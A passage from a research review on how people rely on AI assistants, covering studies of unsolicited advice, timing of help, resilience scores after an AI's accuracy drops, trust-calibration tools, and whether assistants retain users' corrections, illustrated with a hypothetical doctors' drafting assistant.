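Many AI systems offer help before anyone requests it, such as a search summary or the suggested end of a sentence. *To Solicit or Not to Solicit?* (Nair, Gressel and colleagues, 2025), a large randomised study, found that people who received help only on request engaged with it more critically and were less likely to be misled than people who received it without asking.

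Having to ask may offer little protection if people ask almost every time. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films. The researchers chose questions that the AI nearly always got wrong, and participants could decline to answer. In one experiment people could request the AI's answer, and in another it appeared automatically. These were the results when no money was at stake:

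| | Declined to answer without AI | Declined to answer with AI | Right answers with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request | 32% | 2% | 11% |
| AI shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 7% |

People who could request advice did so for 5.3 of the six questions on average, so most of them saw nearly as much bad advice as those who had no choice. When they gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, they requested advice on 4.5 questions and got 16% right. The small difference in accuracy between the two formats fits Nair and colleagues' finding, but it comes from separate experiments and could have other causes.

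Unrequested help can also improve decisions when the advice is good. In BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), participants imagined being a taxi driver. A reliable app showed that one route made drivers late 11% of the time and another 15%. Some participants read that they had taken the better route but their passenger had missed a flight. This raised the share who chose the worse route next time by 32 percentage points among people without AI, but by only 10 points among people who had to consult a chatbot first. The 10-point effect was significantly smaller than the effect among people who could choose whether to consult the chatbot. However, 70% of the people who had to use the chatbot finished the study, compared with 83% of those who had a choice and 94% of those without AI, so the people who stayed may have been more patient or more interested in AI.

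People who ask for help already differ from people who don't, so comparing the two groups is also misleading. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people who requested advice on planning an event had more confidence in the AI and less in themselves than those who didn't. The tester should therefore randomly assign doctors to receive either automatic drafts or a button that produces a draft, and count everyone in the button group, including those who never press it.

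The tester should also record how often people switch the help off, because a doctor who has switched off an irritating assistant will accept none of its faults but will also miss its good warnings. Mayer and Steyvers (2025), in *A Cognitive Framework for Strategic AI Communication*, gave 198 people a visual task with a deliberately annoying assistant that was right 80% of the time. People were more likely to turn it off the more often it had recently popped up, and more likely to turn it back on when trials were harder. They also followed its advice too often on easy trials and too rarely on hard ones.

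### Too early or too late

Warnings in cars and control rooms have to come at the right moment, because a warning that comes before anything looks wrong can seem like a false alarm, and one that comes too late leaves no time to act. A warning's content also matters. INSEAD Knowledge describes an experiment that gave chess players either a recommended move or only an alert that the current move was critical. Recommendations improved the immediate decision more, but alerts also led to stronger play in the moves that followed. To study timing, a tester could show the doctor the same dose warning before she reads a draft, while she reads it or when she presses send. The tester would then count how many wrong doses she corrects and how many warnings she dismisses.

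Help with a longer piece of work can come too early in another sense, by arriving before people have thought about the problem. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, had 393 people act as city councillors. Using seven documents of mixed quality, they wrote an essay on whether to accept a company's offer to settle a dispute over polluted water. They had 10 or 30 minutes, and a chatbot was available for the first third of that time, throughout, for the last third or not at all. The essays earned points for valid arguments and careful use of sources, and lost points for errors:

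| Time available | Chatbot early | Chatbot throughout | Chatbot late | No chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, people did better if they had the chatbot from the start than if they got it late. With 30 minutes, people did better if they got it late, although none of the individual differences was statistically significant. Extra time helped mainly those who had begun alone. They added about two arguments that the chatbot had not given them, while people who had the chatbot from the start added almost none. With 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout also remembered less of the documents than people who never had it.

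The chatbot's answers were generally accurate, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether early help makes people miss errors. Kokje and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, found that delaying an AI's advice and showing it only in some cases can reduce over-reliance, but people then ignore correct advice more often. *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* reports no difference in performance at spotting deepfakes between people who saw the advice while deciding and those who saw it after a first judgement.

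This creates a problem for RAIR and RSR, because asking for a first answer delays the advice. In ordinary work the doctor sees the draft immediately. If writing down a dose first makes her less likely to accept a wrong one, her RSR will be higher in the test than in her normal work. The tester can estimate the difference by planting similar faults in two sets of letters and asking the doctor to note the dose she expects before seeing the draft for only one set. Unlike a first failure, this change is easy to reverse, so every doctor can do both sets, with half starting on each.

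## Measuring loss and recovery when the AI gets worse

An AI system can get worse and stay worse. A supplier may replace the model behind the doctors' drafting assistant with a cheaper one, or doctors may start using new drugs that the model's training data didn't cover. A lasting change in how often an AI is right is called a reliability shift. After a shift, a doctor may do very badly for a week and then adjust, or do slightly worse for months. The tester has to measure how far her work declines, how long the decline lasts and whether she recovers.

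*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) proposes the Resilience Stress Test. It adapts the calculations engineers use to measure how much a system loses in a disruption, such as an earthquake, and how quickly it recovers. Liu tried the method on data from five earlier studies with 1,074 participants in total, but inspected the data while developing it, so the results illustrate the method more than they test it.

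### How the score works

The tester first chooses a "protected function", which is the part of the person's work that should survive the AI's decline. For the doctors, it could be the share of letters that go out with the right dose. If q₀ is a person's performance before the shift and q(t) is their performance at a later time t, their normalised performance is

p(t) = q(t) ÷ q₀

A p of 1 means that nothing has changed, and a p of 0.5 means that performance has halved. Three scores follow from it:

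- Deepest loss: D = 1 − the lowest value of p(t)
- Accumulated loss: L = the average of 1 − p(t) over the observation period
- Preserved function: FR = 1 − L

Any period when the person does better than before counts as zero loss. D and L can differ greatly, because a decline that lasts an afternoon may have the same lowest point as one that lasts three months.

Only one of the five studies included a lasting shift in the AI's accuracy. *Data on human decision, feedback, and confidence* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 100 people who knew the rules of chess each worked through 30 puzzles. In each puzzle they chose a move, saw an AI's suggestion, made a final move, and learned whether it was good or bad. For half of them, the AI suggested the best move in 80% of the first 20 puzzles and in only 20% of the last ten. Its other suggestions were always losing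 moves. For the other half, the AI started at 20% and improved to 80%.

In the group whose AI got worse, 69.6% of final moves were good in puzzles 11 to 20. The share fell to 20.8% in puzzles 21 to 25 and rose to 32.8% in puzzles 26 to 30. The scores are therefore:

- p = 0.208 ÷ 0.696 = 0.299, then 0.328 ÷ 0.696 = 0.471
- D = 1 − 0.299 = 0.701
- L = (0.701 + 0.529) ÷ 2 = 0.615
- FR = 1 − 0.615 = 0.385

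On average, the players kept a little under 40% of their earlier performance. They improved by 12 percentage points between the last two blocks (95% confidence interval about 5 to 19 points), which suggests that they were adjusting. Liu also found that, of the 48 players whose baseline was high enough to divide by safely, only 4 (8.3%) had regained 90% of it by the last five puzzles.

The moves that players chose before seeing the AI's suggestion showed no comparable change, so the puzzles had not simply become harder. But FR depends on which puzzles count as the baseline. It rose from 0.385 to 0.443 when Liu used all of the first 20 puzzles instead of puzzles 11 to 20.

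### Losing good help or following bad advice

The chess study uses performance with a good AI as its baseline, so a player who rightly stops listening to a bad AI and relies on their own skill will still show a loss. That player may look no better than one who keeps following the AI.

Suppose Dr Shah and Dr Lund start using the assistant for an unfamiliar kind of letter, and an update then makes its drafts much worse:

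| | Right with the good assistant | Right with the bad assistant | Right unaided | FR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Shah | 80% | 60% | 60% | 0.75 |
| Dr Lund | 80% | 60% | 75% | 0.75 |

The two doctors have the same FR and the same D. But Shah is doing as well as she can alone, while Lund would do much better if he switched the assistant off. Recording the unaided level, u, makes it possible to split the loss into two parts:

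q₀ − q = (q₀ − u) + (u − q)

The first part is the benefit of good help, which disappeared when the assistant got worse, and the second is the harm done by bad advice. Shah's 20-point loss is all lost help, while Lund's is 5 points of lost help and 15 points of harm. This split is an addition to Liu's method. For future tests, Liu recommends a baseline of either unaided work or stable performance before the shift, but a tester needs both to tell these doctors apart.

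The same problem makes the 8.3% recovery figure hard to interpret. To count as recovered, an average player must score 0.63, which is 90% of the baseline. A player who could find a good move alone in 40% of puzzles would score 0.40 by ignoring the bad AI. Even if they recognised every good suggestion, they would reach only about 0.52 (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.20), so they could adjust perfectly and still not count as recovered.

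Liu reports that the unaided level did not shift but does not give the level itself, so the chess loss cannot be split in this way. Someone who followed every suggestion would have been right about 20% of the time after the shift, close to the 20.8% that the players managed at first, but weak players who ignored the AI could have scored the same. The original analysis, *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), makes it likely that bad advice did some of the damage. It found that whether players accepted the AI's suggestions depended on their confidence in themselves, not their confidence in the AI. Players often blamed themselves for bad results and went on relying on a poor AI. A tester who asks only about trust in the AI would miss the effect of self-confidence.

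### Small samples exaggerate the loss

Individual scores also show an apparent loss from chance alone, because good stretches count as zero loss and bad ones count in full. Suppose a player is right 70% of the time both before and after the shift, and the tester scores two blocks of five puzzles. Even if the baseline is measured exactly, the player's average FR will be about 0.88 and their average D about 0.21. Pooling many people's results before calculating the scores reduces this error, and a comparison group whose AI stays the same shows how much of it remains.

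FR also doesn't depend on the order of events. Someone whose p goes from 0.3 to 0.9 has the same FR, 0.6, as someone whose p goes from 0.9 to 0.3, even though the first person recovered and the second collapsed late. The tester should always plot performance over time alongside the scores.

The chess experiment is also a poor guide to how quickly people would adjust at work. It took place in one sitting, with only ten puzzles after the shift. Players learned at once whether each final move was good, whereas a doctor may not discover a wrong dose for weeks. The fall from 80% to 20% was unusually large and sudden. Once a player's AI got worse, it never improved again, so "recovery" here means coping with a bad AI. Peters and Scharlau, by contrast, restored good advice, and their participants' performance recovered.

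### When only some answers are wrong

Most studies contain scattered wrong answers and no lasting shift. For these, Liu uses only the cases in which the AI was wrong and compares people's answers before and after its advice:

- B⁻ = the share of answers that were right before the advice
- CP⁻ = the share that were right after it
- Δ⁻ = CP⁻ − B⁻

Unlike RSR, which covers only cases in which the person was right at first, these scores cover every case in which the AI was wrong. Liu's results for three of the studies were:

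| Task | People | B⁻ | CP⁻ | Δ⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 244 | 0.512 | 0.340 | −0.172 |
| Dermatology | 223 | 0.510 | 0.439 | −0.071 |
| Trip planning | 258 | 0.473 | 0.457 | −0.016 |

The art data come from *Psychological traits and appropriate reliance*, in which Küper and Krämer had people match works of art to their periods. The AI gave the wrong period for 5 of the 24 works. Wrong advice led people to miss about a third of the answers they would otherwise have got right.

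The dermatologists lost less, but mainly because they rarely took the AI's advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), the dermatologists judged whether 24 skin lesions were benign or malignant, first alone and then with an AI that they knew was about 80% accurate. They switched to the right answer in only 139 of the 1,384 cases where they were initially wrong and the AI was right.

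The published counts show what the advice did overall:

| AI's advice | Cases | Right before advice | Right after advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 4,237 | 2,853 | 2,986 | +133 |
| Wrong | 1,115 | 569 | 490 | −79 |

The AI added 54 right answers in 5,352 cases, a gain of one percentage point. Right advice improved accuracy by 3.1 points and wrong advice reduced it by 7.1, so the gain depended on the AI being right much more often than wrong. If the dermatologists had kept responding to right and wrong advice in the same way, the AI would have stopped helping once its accuracy fell below

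7.1 ÷ (7.1 + 3.1) ≈ 69%

The AI was right in 79% of cases, so a ten-point drop in accuracy would have eliminated the benefit. A tester can calculate the same break-even point for any group before a shift happens. This figure is only an estimate, because people may become more careful when they notice more errors.

In the art study, people who had more right answers after wrong advice tended to do worse on the 19 works for which the advice was right, with a correlation of −0.419. General knowledge of art helps with both sets, so it should have pushed the correlation in the positive direction. The correlation was stronger, at −0.613, for Δ⁻, which removes the effect of a person's starting ability on the wrong-advice cases. The people who resisted wrong advice were largely those who resisted advice in general, though the link was weaker among the dermatologists. Liu therefore recommends always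 reporting performance on right advice as well.

### Starting ability and self-knowledge

The trip-planning study shows why B⁻ matters. Participants planned trips at three levels of complexity and under two kinds of uncertainty. After wrong advice, the share of right answers ranged from 21% to 72% across the six conditions and varied significantly with complexity. Without B⁻, we can't tell from these figures whether bad advice does more damage when a task is complicated.

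But people had scored about the same in each condition before they saw the advice, so most of what looked like vulnerability to bad advice was difficulty that the advice had not caused. After Liu adjusted for these earlier scores, the evidence for an effect of complexity was weak (p = 0.119), though the effect did not reverse and may still be real.

The fifth study, *Knowing About Knowing*, tested whether people handle bad advice better when they understand their own ability. Its 249 participants answered two batches of six logic questions with help from an AI that was wrong about two in each batch. Between the batches, half of them took a four-question tutorial that explained their mistakes. Among those who had misjudged their first score, the average error in their estimates fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14.

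People assessed themselves better after the tutorial, but they did not answer better when the AI's advice was wrong. Liu estimates that the tutorial changed their share of right answers on those questions by −1.4 percentage points, with a confidence interval from about −9 to +6. A moderate benefit is still possible, but measuring self-assessment can't replace measuring what people do.

The flat average may also hide opposite changes. In the original analysis, RSR rose from 0.29 to 0.52 among people who had overestimated themselves and fell from 0.72 to 0.30 among those who had underestimated themselves. The tutorial may have taught the first group to think harder and left the second worse off. However, chance could produce much of this pattern. Someone who does unusually well in the first batch by luck is more likely to have underestimated their score, and will probably do less well in the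 second batch with or without a tutorial. The reverse applies to someone who does unusually badly. Each batch had only two wrong-advice questions, so luck could affect the results considerably. The analysis of these two groups covered only people who took the tutorial, so it cannot separate the tutorial's effect from chance.

### A shift that lasts for weeks

Nobody has run the Resilience Stress Test as a planned experiment over weeks or months. A version for the doctors could use stored cases in training sessions, since an assistant that is often wrong about doses would be too dangerous in live work. The design below combines Liu's scores with a comparison with unaided work and a return to good advice.

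Twenty doctors each complete 20 cases a week with the assistant and another 20 without it. For two weeks the assistant is right 95% of the time, for four weeks it is right 60% of the time, and then it returns to 95%. The results might look like this, with invented figures:

| Week | Assistant right | Doctors right with assistant | Doctors right unaided | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 95% | 94% | 85% | 1.00 |
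| 3 | 60% | 70% | 85% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 60% | 78% | 85% | 0.83 |
| 5 | 60% | 85% | 85% | 0.90 |
| 6 | 60% | 85% | 85% | 0.90 |
| 7 | 95% | 87% | 85% | 0.93 |
| 8 | 95% | 93% | 85% | 0.99 |

Over the four bad weeks, D is 0.26 and FR is 0.85. The average loss is 14.5 percentage points, of which 9 are lost help and 5.5 are harm from bad advice. All the harm occurs in weeks 3 and 4, and by week 5 the doctors are doing as well as they would alone. In week 7 the assistant is as good as it ever was, but the doctors are still 7 points below their baseline, which suggests they are now rejecting good drafts. A test that ended in week 6 would miss this under-reliance.

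With an intraclass correlation of 0.1, each weekly figure has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. The 15-point gap in week 3 would stand out, but the 7-point gap in week 4 might not. A second group of doctors, whose assistant stays at 95% throughout, would show how much of any change came from practice, boredom or chance. If unaided performance also fell over the eight weeks, the doctors might be losing skill or interest, and the split would have to use each week's unaided figure.

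A tester can calculate the same scores after an unplanned shift. The weekly run of standard requests shows when the assistant's quality fell, and the records from before that date supply the baseline. The results are less certain because there is usually no comparison group.

Scores from different tests are comparable only if the shift was the same. An FR of 0.85 after a fall from 95% to 60% can't be used to predict what would happen after a fall to 90%, which people might not notice. Liu therefore recommends reporting the task, the baseline, the size of the shift and the length of the observation period with every score.

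### Tracking trust as it changes

Weekly averages can miss the moment when a person notices that something is wrong. Some researchers have built systems that track the person and the AI from one exchange to the next. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot that calculates two scores between 0 and 1 during a conversation. The first estimates how much the person trusts the chatbot, and the second estimates how trustworthy the chatbot is. If the first score exceeds the second by more than a set threshold, the system records over-trust and shows a warning. If the first score is lower than the second by more than the threshold, the system records under-trust.

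Fifteen people used the chatbot for tasks in hiring, finance or law, which produced 144 logged steps. A hidden researcher sometimes inserted flaws into the chatbot's answers. After 16 of the 25 recorded drops in quality, the estimate of the person's trust did not change. About 85% of that estimate came from whether the person accepted or rejected the answer and 15% from their ratings, so in the terms used here it mostly measures reliance. The participants may have missed the flaws or thought them too minor to matter. The screen also displayed both estimates throughout, which could have influenced what people did.

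The warnings seem to have had little effect. The trust estimate stayed the same on 21 of the 26 steps where the system recorded over-trust and showed only a warning. The warnings were also common, because the gap exceeded the threshold on 103 of the 144 steps.

Many of these alarms resulted from how the system worked. The chatbot's initial score was 0.925, taken from its underlying model's result on MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam for AI models. People's initial trust averaged 0.658, so all 15 sessions opened in "under-trust" before anyone had asked a question. The system also lowered the chatbot's score for a flawed answer before the person had seen that answer. In one legal session, a flaw cut the score to 0.492 while the person's trust remained at 0.876, and the system recorded severe over-trust. Once the person had seen the answer and responded, their trust fell to 0.650.

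Ding and colleagues acknowledge these problems and that an observer assigned the chatbot's scores by judgement. They conclude that a future version should keep the evidence behind each number instead of acting only on the difference between the numbers. The detailed log is the useful part for a reliance test. A tester who knows which answers contain planted faults can record when each fault appeared on the screen and when the person first checked, corrected or rejected something, without converting either time into a trust score.

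Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, measure trust calibration without using trust ratings. Their "trust calibration distance" is the reward a person and an AI could have earned by always choosing the best answer, minus the reward they earned. In data from 21 endoscopists who diagnosed bowel lesions with an AI's help, each right diagnosis earned a point and each wrong one lost a point. The doctors earned 5,979 of a possible 8,619 points, so the distance was 2,640.

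That number is exactly twice the number of wrong diagnoses, so it measures performance. Calling it trust calibration adds little, because it does not distinguish a doctor who followed bad advice from one who rejected good advice, and it also counts cases in which the doctor and the AI were both wrong from the start.

Henrique and Santos's second proposal is more useful. It uses a contextual bandit, an algorithm that chooses between options using information about the situation and learns from the reward that follows. The bandit estimated the best answer to each case from the case's details and the opinions of the person and the AI. It then marked each opinion as one to trust if it matched that estimate, and as one not to trust if it didn't. On the endoscopy data, the best of three algorithms would have earned 7,858 points, while another would have earned 4,380, fewer than the doctors had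 earned alone. A different algorithm came first on each of the three datasets, and someone would have to choose one before knowing which would do best.

In principle, such an indicator could show a doctor that the assistant has become unreliable for one kind of letter while remaining good at the rest. But it depends on accurate feedback arriving immediately after each decision, which rarely happens in medicine. Henrique and Santos also shuffled the order of the cases 100 times, which removes any change over time, and no one used the indicator while making decisions. To find out whether it can detect a reliability shift, researchers would have to run it on cases in their original order, with a known drop in the AI's accuracy and the normal delays in feedback to doctors.

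## Correcting the same error again and again

A doctor who finds a wrong dose in a letter drafted by an AI assistant can fix it and send the letter, and she can also tell the assistant what it got wrong. If the same kind of error recurs over the next few weeks, she may get better at spotting it, or she may stop looking. To find out which happens, the tester makes one kind of error recur, makes sure that someone corrects it each time, and records whether the person's or the AI's behaviour changes and stays changed.

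There are three kinds of correction. A person may correct the AI, as the doctor does. The AI may correct a person, for instance by flagging a dose that the doctor typed herself. Outside feedback, such as a pharmacist's monthly report on the assistant's errors, may correct the person's view of the AI. The table lists what to record for each. Published studies cover some of these items, but the full set was put together for this report and nobody has validated it.

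| | Person corrects the AI | AI corrects the person | Feedback corrects the person's view of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Corrections needed before the AI stops making the error | Warnings needed before the person stops making the error | Reported failures needed before the person's estimates and checking change |
| Next session | The AI's error rate in a fresh conversation | The person's error rate before any warning appears | Estimates and catch rate a week later |
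| Similar cases | Same kind of error with other drugs | Same kind of error with other drugs | Checking of similar letters, and of unrelated ones |
| Stopping | Share of caught faults that the person reports to the AI | Share of warnings dismissed unread | Reports left unopened |

The last column includes unrelated letters because people can apply a correction too broadly. A doctor who learns that the assistant gets recently changed doses wrong should check other changed prescriptions more carefully, but she has no new reason to doubt its appointment times.

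### How people revise their view of an AI

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju had 240 people do three tasks with the same simulated AI. The AI was right 30% of the time when finding grammar errors, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Each task had ten rounds, and the order of the tasks varied. In each round, people either gave their own answer or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

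The researchers compared these estimates with a standard formula:

expected accuracy = (S × p₀ + right answers) ÷ (S + all answers)

Here p₀ is the person's starting estimate, and S measures how firmly they hold it, expressed as a number of imaginary earlier answers. Laplace's rule of succession is the case in which p₀ is 50% and S is 2. A doctor who starts at 70% with an S of 10 should lower their estimate to 64% after one wrong answer and to 47% after five in a row.

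People adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but on average only about half as far as the formula required. At that rate, the doctor's estimate would still be about 58% after five straight errors. Estimates also partly carried over from one task to the next, although the tasks had little in common. People who finished one task with an estimate 10 points higher started the next one 3 to 4 points higher.

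People with higher estimates handed cases to the AI more often, but the link was modest. By the researchers' figures, a 10-point higher estimate raised the odds of handing over a case by 17% to 20%. Someone who would otherwise hand over half the cases would then hand over about 54%.

An average of one half could mean that everyone changes their estimates half as much as they should, or that some estimates change by the full amount and others don't change at all. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalyses the same 7,200 estimates and finds that 67.3% were identical to the one before. Across all rounds, people changed their estimates 0.49 times as much as the formula required. Among only the estimates that changed, the figure was 0.95. This second figure overstates how well people updated, because it leaves out every time they should have changed their estimate and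 didn't.

An unchanged estimate isn't always a failure to learn. Someone at 90% with an S of 10 should rise by less than one point after a right answer, and few people would adjust a slider for that. Rounding and tiredness would also leave estimates unchanged. But some people do seem to have missed what the feedback could have taught them. Those whose estimates never changed in 30 rounds began about as far from the AI's true accuracy as everyone else (29.5 points compared with 30.5), and the feedback they saw was just as surprising. By the end they were still 29.5 points off, while the others had narrowed the gap to 21.1.

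Knowledge of AI, enjoyment of hard thinking and general trust in automation did not predict whose estimates would stay flat during a task, so a questionnaire about these traits would not have identified those people. Many people whose estimates stayed flat in one task shifted their estimates in another.

People changed their estimates most often at the start, in 36% to 37% of cases during the first three rounds and in about 29% to 33% after that. They may have stopped bothering, or they may have had less reason to change their estimates as evidence built up. In a long test, it makes sense to ask for estimates once a month instead of after every draft, and to compare them with the catch rate. If a doctor's estimate falls but she keeps approving the same wrong doses, the feedback has changed her opinion without improving her checking. If her catch rate rises while her estimate stays flat, she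 has learned to catch more errors, which matters more.

### Learning to adjust for the AI's confidence

People can learn quickly when feedback reveals a simple pattern. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), Li and Steyvers showed 200 people an animation of coloured dots, then told them which colour an AI had judged more common and how confident the AI was. Participants judged whether the AI was right. The colours were equally common, so the stated confidence was the only clue. The AI was right half the time. Its confidence was reasonable for one group, too high for a second and too low for a third. For a fourth group the scale was reversed, so high confidence usually meant a wrong answer. Participants learned after each of the 50 rounds whether they had judged correctly.

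| AI's stated confidence | Correct judgements, rounds 1–10 | Correct judgements, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Most people could learn to correct for AI confidence that was too high or too low, but many could not learn to interpret a reversed confidence scale. People with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first but only 19% by the end. In the reversed-scale group, 44% of people got 60% or fewer of the last 20 rounds right, compared with fewer than 15% of people in the other groups.

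The experiment gave people nearly ideal conditions for learning. In a typical nine-minute session, they saw around 25 errors and got immediate feedback on each. A doctor whose assistant is wrong 5% of the time would have to read 500 drafts to see 25 errors, and she might never find out about some of them. The experiment also had no second session, so it can't show whether the learning lasts. A reliance test should include a later set of cases without feedback, some with the familiar pattern and some with a new drug or a different kind of letter.

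### When the AI corrects an expert

In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), Kim, Daneshi and colleagues had 157 people play a student who plans a timetable with an academic adviser. For about half of them, the adviser overlooked an invalid course. The mistake came to light in one of three ways: the adviser checked a rule book, the adviser asked an AI assistant to check, or an AI that was monitoring the session flagged it. Everyone ended up with a valid timetable. Afterwards they rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they were to use the adviser again:

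| | No adviser error | Adviser error, later corrected | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 6.36 | 4.39 | 1.97 |
| Adviser asks the AI to check | 6.10 | 4.89 | 1.21 |
| AI checks automatically | 5.93 | 5.32 | 0.61 |

The adviser's mistakes also reduced people's trust in the adviser. But people who saw the AI catch a mistake did not trust the AI significantly more than people who saw no mistake. Trust in the adviser seemed to fall less when an AI was involved, but each group had only 22 to 29 people, so the differences in how far it fell could be due to chance.

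These results don't show that people gave the AI too little credit. By the formula above, someone who thinks an AI is right 80% of the time, with an S of 10, should raise that estimate only to 82% after one good catch. The AI in this experiment was never wrong, and each person used it in a single session of about 17 minutes, so nobody knows how people would have responded to ten good catches or a false alarm.

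Kim and colleagues also asked the person receiving the advice, while a reliance test is mainly about the person the AI corrects. If patients lose confidence in a doctor when they see the AI correct her, she has a reason to switch the checking off, and the tester should record whether she does. As in an authority challenge, some of the AI's corrections should be wrong. It also helps to count the errors she makes before any warning appears. If the AI catches ten wrong doses a month in spring and still catches ten a month in autumn, it is protecting her patients, but she hasn't learned from the corrections.

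### Apologies and explanations

Research on "trust repair" studies how to win back people's trust after a machine fails, and it usually measures success by whether trust returns. In a test of reliance, restored trust is a good result only if someone has fixed the fault. Otherwise, people are going back to relying on a system that will fail again.

Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, had 30 students work with a four-legged robot. In one task it fetched foam bricks for a wall, and in the other it reported how many bricks were left in the store. In each task the robot succeeded once and failed once. It then displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Average trust, on a scale from 0 to 100, went as follows:

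| Task | After success | After failure | After apology | Share of lost trust regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching bricks | 76.5 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 44% |
| Counting bricks | 74.2 | 54.1 | 61.8 | 38% |

The robot had done nothing between its failure and its apology to suggest that it would perform better. Participants seem to have partly recognised this. In the fetching task, the robot's warmth ratings returned to the high 70s after the apology, while its competence ratings reached only the low 60s. Everyone received the apology, so some of the recovery might have happened without it. The study measured trust and whether people would give the robot a similar job again, but not whether people and robot worked better together afterwards.

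*Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* (Han and Ko, 2025) tested whether an explanation restores trust after an AI financial adviser makes a mistake. In the published peer-review record, a reviewer of the first version noted that trust had fully recovered by the third round in every condition, so the explanation may not have caused the recovery. This study, too, measured trust, and the participants' investment choices were hypothetical.

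A better test would vary the apology and the repair separately. The doctors would work on stored cases, and half of them would see a message in which the assistant apologises for its dosing errors. Some doctors in each half would get a version with the errors fixed, and the rest would get the unfixed version. Doctors with the fixed version should come to accept more of its drafts about doses, with or without an apology. If the apology makes doctors with the unfixed version accept more wrong doses, it has done harm, even if they feel better about the assistant.

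### Does the assistant keep a correction?

Fixing the fault is usually the supplier's job, but users also try to fix it by telling the assistant what it got wrong. Recent studies suggest that this only sometimes works, even within a single conversation.

An assistant may accept a correction without fully acting on it. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Correction*, gave two Gemini 2.5 models ambiguous requests and clarified them a turn later. In coding tasks, the models acknowledged the clarification 93.5% of the time but changed their work accordingly only 86.4% of the time. In writing tasks, they acknowledged it 84.0% of the time and changed their work 94.3% of the time. Whether a model acknowledges a clarification is therefore a poor guide to whether it has acted on it. In a small follow-up test, instructing the model to discard its earlier assumptions and start again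 raised its success rate from 17.5% to 27.5%.

Newer models also struggle. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 414 tasks. In one, a user who is buying four bags of something suggests two instead, and then either confirms the change or drops it. These were the models' average scores:

| How the user gave the task | Correct answers |
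|---|---|
| Original task in one message | 92% |
| Changed task in one message | 91% |
| Original task over several messages | 55% |
| The same, with two clarifying questions added | 51% |
| The same, with a change accepted | 50% |
| The same, with a change proposed and then rejected | 47% |

Most of the damage came from spreading the task over several messages, and accepting a change did only slightly more damage than asking harmless questions. A user who has corrected an assistant may therefore get better results by starting a new conversation and stating the whole corrected request at once.

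AI models sometimes repeat an answer after receiving evidence that it is wrong. In *The Cost of Conversation* (2026), models answered questions about videos and then received a clue that ruled out their answer. Fourteen open models repeated the ruled-out answer on 29% to 65% of these turns, and four leading commercial models did so on 15% to 29%.

An assistant can also follow a correction at first and later stop. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, gave seven models a standing instruction, such as to reply in exactly three bullet points, and continued the conversation. In 88.6% of the failures they examined, the model could still state the instruction it had just broken. Asking an assistant whether it remembers a correction therefore doesn't test whether it will apply it. Models can also go back to following withdrawn instructions. In *StateWise* (2026), a model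 without special training went back to obeying a cancelled rule 9% to 13% of the time on every later turn, with no sign of improvement over the conversation.

The next session is harder still, because the assistant has to store the correction, retrieve it and act on it. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, took corrections from 32 long records of real work with coding agents and built 19 new tasks to which they applied. A typical correction told the agent to delete its temporary files before finishing. Six models followed the users' preferences this often, on average:

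- 31.6% with no record of the corrections
- 42.5% with a memory system called Mem0 that retrieved past corrections
- 55.0% with the full list of rules in front of them
- 70.1% when each relevant rule stated where it applied and software checked the work against it

Even with the full list of rules in view, the models broke nearly half of those that applied. Checking the agent's work helped more than reminding it of the rules. In a further test with simulated users, GPT-5.6 Sol's violation rate on one set of tasks was 93% with Mem0 and 39% with the researchers' own system.

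An AI system's memory can also preserve a user's mistakes. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tested personal agents that keep notes between chats, including mistaken claims they had accepted from the user. Telling the agent to edit its notes worked better than taking the claim back in conversation. Two rounds of editing cut the rate of later failures from 35.3% to 29.9% in one agent and from 36.5% to 30.9% in another, although about three quarters of the saved claims stayed in the notes.

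These studies deal with misunderstandings, changed requests and working preferences, but none followed a factual error, such as a wrong dose, through months of correction. A tester can check the assistant directly, without participants. After correcting one dosing error, the tester sends 20 similar requests later in the same conversation, 20 in fresh conversations the next day and 20 about other drugs, then compares the error rates with those of an uncorrected copy. Repeating the test with a false correction shows whether the assistant stores a user's mistake just as readily.

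### Five rounds of correction

Correcting an AI is a large part of using one. *SWE-chat* (2026) sorted real sessions with coding agents by how the user behaved, and in the most common type, an expert meticulously corrected the agent's work. None of the studies above followed people long enough to see whether they give up correcting the AI.

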